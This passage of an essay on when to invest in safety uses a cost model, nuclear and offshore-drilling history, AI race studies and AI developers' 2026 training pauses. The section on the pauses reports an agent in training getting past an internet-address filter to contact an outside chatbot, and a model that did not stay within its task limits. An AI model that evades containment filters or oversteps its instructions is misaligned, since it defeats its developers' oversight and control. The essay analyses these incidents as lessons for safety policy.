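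That is slightly below 1, so the owner should wait. If the accident would cost 500 times as much as the measure:

0.15 × (5 + 0.01 × 3 × 500) = 0.15 × 20 = 3

The owner should act now, even though the measure has an 85% chance of being a waste of money. This conclusion changes when L is about 56. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | L = 50 | L = 500 |
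|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975: wait | 3: act |
| Later costs no more than now (m = 1) | 0.375: wait | 2.4: act |
| Even chance that the measure is right (q = 0.5) | 3.25: act | 10: act |
| Accident ten times less likely (p = 0.001) | 0.77: wait | 0.975: wait |
| Delay of one year (T = 1) | 0.825: wait | 1.5: act |

The two main columns can also describe the same accident from the owner's and the public's points of view. Suppose the accident would do 500 units of damage, but the owner would go bankrupt or reach a legal limit on liability after paying 50. The owner calculates 0.975 from his own loss and waits, although the public's loss gives 3 and the public would want him to act. He could make this choice even if his beliefs about the danger were correct.

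At Fukushima, a wall would have cost about the same later as earlier, so m was roughly 1. Tsunamis of comparable size struck that coast in 869 and 2011, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000. With an even chance that the wall was the right measure, a three-year delay and a loss 470 times the wall's cost, the result is 0.5 × (1 + 0.001 × 3 × 470), or about 1.2. This only just justifies building, and a manager who gave the wall a 30% chance of being right would have waited. But if TEPCO could have made some rooms watertight and moved a generator uphill for one billion yen, an illustrative figure, the result would have been about 36, making those precautions much easier to justify than the wall.

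The model treats q and p as known, although people usually disagree about both. It assumes that waiting settles whether the measure is right, and that the right measure removes the whole risk. It leaves out interest, the benefits that users lose while engineers add safeguards, and the possibility that a safeguard causes accidents of its own. It allows only two choices, although an owner can often pay for a small experiment first, as the Atomic Energy Commission should have done. It also measures every loss in money, but L has no sensible value for human extinction, and almost any precaution would pass the test if someone set L high enough.

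### Whether AI developers can leave safety until last

Some people have suggested making AI more powerful first and working out how to control it just before it reaches strong general intelligence, when they would know what kind of system they had to control. Ord (2022) rejects this plan because secrets of the first atomic bomb leaked to the Soviet Union. In September 1941 the Soviet Union obtained a summary of a secret British report written that July, and after the war its spies supplied detailed designs of the American plutonium bomb. Ord estimates that key ideas would leak from an AI project within two months to two years of a breakthrough, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Rivals would then be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety.

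Ord's history is better evidence that secrets leak than that the leader's advantage is short. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, because it still had to find uranium and build factories. An AI developer that learned a rival's ideas would likewise need chips and data centres. A thief who copied a finished model's weights would need much less, and could close the gap almost at once. Ord also accepts that only the Soviet Union spied with such success, helped by recruits who believed in communism. Even so, a developer that plans to do its safety work at the end is relying on a lead it may not have.

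Early safety work can also backfire. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two rival states racing to be first to use a risky technology. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weak version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The strongest version is more likely to win the race, but also to cause a disaster that harms both sides. Hatz describes one result as a paradox, in which investing in safety can increase the total risk by encouraging faster deployment.

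Suppose the strong version has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and the weak one 5%, and that both states are cautious enough to use the weak one. Researchers then reduce the strong version's risk to 15%. One state now decides that the risk is acceptable and switches to the strong version, which raises the world's risk from 5% to 15%. If the researchers had reduced the strong version's risk to 2%, everyone would have been safer even after the switch. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a partial safety improvement may do harm when a thorough one would not.

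Better safeguards can speed up deployment only if danger was holding somebody back. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements reduce risk more reliably between bitter rivals, who would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. If AI companies already release models about as fast as they can, better safeguards would do little to speed them up. The study models competition between states, and nobody has tested its findings on companies. Still, it gives some reason to attach conditions to safety work, so that a developer that improves its monitoring does not immediately use the improvement to justify running more agents.

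Model raising, the proposal to build values into a model throughout its training, would be about the earliest possible investment in safety. *From Model Training to Model Raising*, by Aydin and colleagues, proposes rewriting the training text so that the model reads all of it as the experience of a single narrator. Instead of the bare text of *Moby-Dick*, the model would read an account in which "I" am reading *Moby-Dick* today. Existing models would do the rewriting, and lessons would go from simple to complex. Aydin and colleagues hope this would make knowledge and values hard to separate, so that users could not easily strip the values out.

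The timing argument for this method is strong. Developers cannot add it to a finished model, so m is the cost of training a new one. But q is unknown, because the proposal includes no experiments and the earlier work it cites as encouraging, by Tomek Korbak and others, used small models. A developer that adopted the method everywhere would also have to choose the model's values before seeing how it behaved, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. A sensible first step would be to train a few small models this way and try to corrupt them, which would cost little compared with a frontier training run.

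### The pauses of 2026

So far, developers have mostly invested in safety late. On 18 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach became public, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

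OpenAI's restart did not last long. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

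As far as is known, OpenAI mainly lost time and a product release because of the pause. It has not put a dollar figure on these losses. The Business Times reported in August that the company's sales were running at more than $40 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion every two weeks. Existing products stayed on sale, so OpenAI probably lost much less than that, though expensive computers may have stood idle and competitors had time to catch up.

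These fixes were cheap compared with the reactor retrofits, because engineers could repair the test environment and resume training without tearing out concrete. For containment, m may therefore be fairly low. The case for paying earlier rests on the other terms. A test environment for agents that can attack computers obviously needs isolating, so q was close to 1 before the breach, and each month of delay exposed other companies to harm.

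OpenAI also discovered late that GPT-6.1 Astra tended to exceed its instructions, and this kind of problem is more expensive to fix. If the tendency comes from a model's training, a better filter will not remove it, and the developer may have to repeat part of the training or give up the product. OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a model it had planned to sell, but it would have lost less if it had found the problem halfway through training. This is a reason to test saved copies of a model during training.

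### Whether reform has to wait for a disaster

Companies can pause on their own, but lasting rules need political support, which has often come after deaths or a meltdown. According to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), many researchers expect AI to follow the same path, with governments accepting strict and costly measures only after a harmful incident.

Some safety reforms in the energy industry were not prompted by an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission tightened its cooling standards although emergency cooling had never failed in an accident. Congress split up the commission in 1974, five years before Three Mile Island, partly because the hearings on emergency cooling had embarrassed it. In both cases, a failed experiment became public, insiders testified, and an organised group had the expertise to question officials. But these reforms were narrower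 than those that followed Three Mile Island. They changed the regulator and its calculations but did little to change how operators were trained or how warnings were shared.

Some changes come quickly after a disaster, but technical rules take longer. Reactor owners set up INPO within months, and the American government broke up its offshore drilling agency within 18 months of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The main new federal rule on blowout preventers and well control came in April 2016, six years after the explosion, and the next administration loosened it in May 2019. Members of the presidential commission on the spill gave Congress a D in 2012 for its response. A reform that takes six years to write may come into force after most of its supporters have turned to other issues.

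Hatz reports a similar period after the invention of nuclear weapons. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities over to an international body, but the plans failed as the Cold War set in. The plans concerned arms control, which is harder than industrial safety because rival states have to trust one another. The length of this period is therefore a poor guide to how long voters would stay interested in AI safety after an accident.

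Waiting could also make agreement harder, as David Victor warned in the Los Angeles Times, because more companies, in China and elsewhere, will learn to work at the frontier. In the model, m grows with the number of firms that have to agree.

Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud computing companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an emergency plan with a public authority in advance. Each plan would state what the organisation would do in a set of imagined emergencies and what would trigger those actions. The authority would look for gaps and contradictions, such as two organisations that each expect the other to cut off an escaped model. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger occurred.

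Companies have reasons to resist because, as Mengesha points out, a published trigger reduces their freedom to bargain, and they bear the cost of preparing while everyone shares the benefit. In experiments on climate cooperation that he cites, players invested much less in preventing a shared catastrophe when they did not know where the danger point lay, even if they all wanted to avoid it. AI developers are in much the same situation. But written plans meet Collingridge's test better than most early measures do, because they cost little and participants can correct them after every drill.

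Preparation also affects what a government can do when a disaster creates support for reform. Lord Cullen could recommend safety cases for a whole industry in 1990 because British nuclear regulators had been using them for 25 years. If he had needed to invent and test the method first, the 1992 rules would have come much later, when fewer people were thinking about Piper Alpha.
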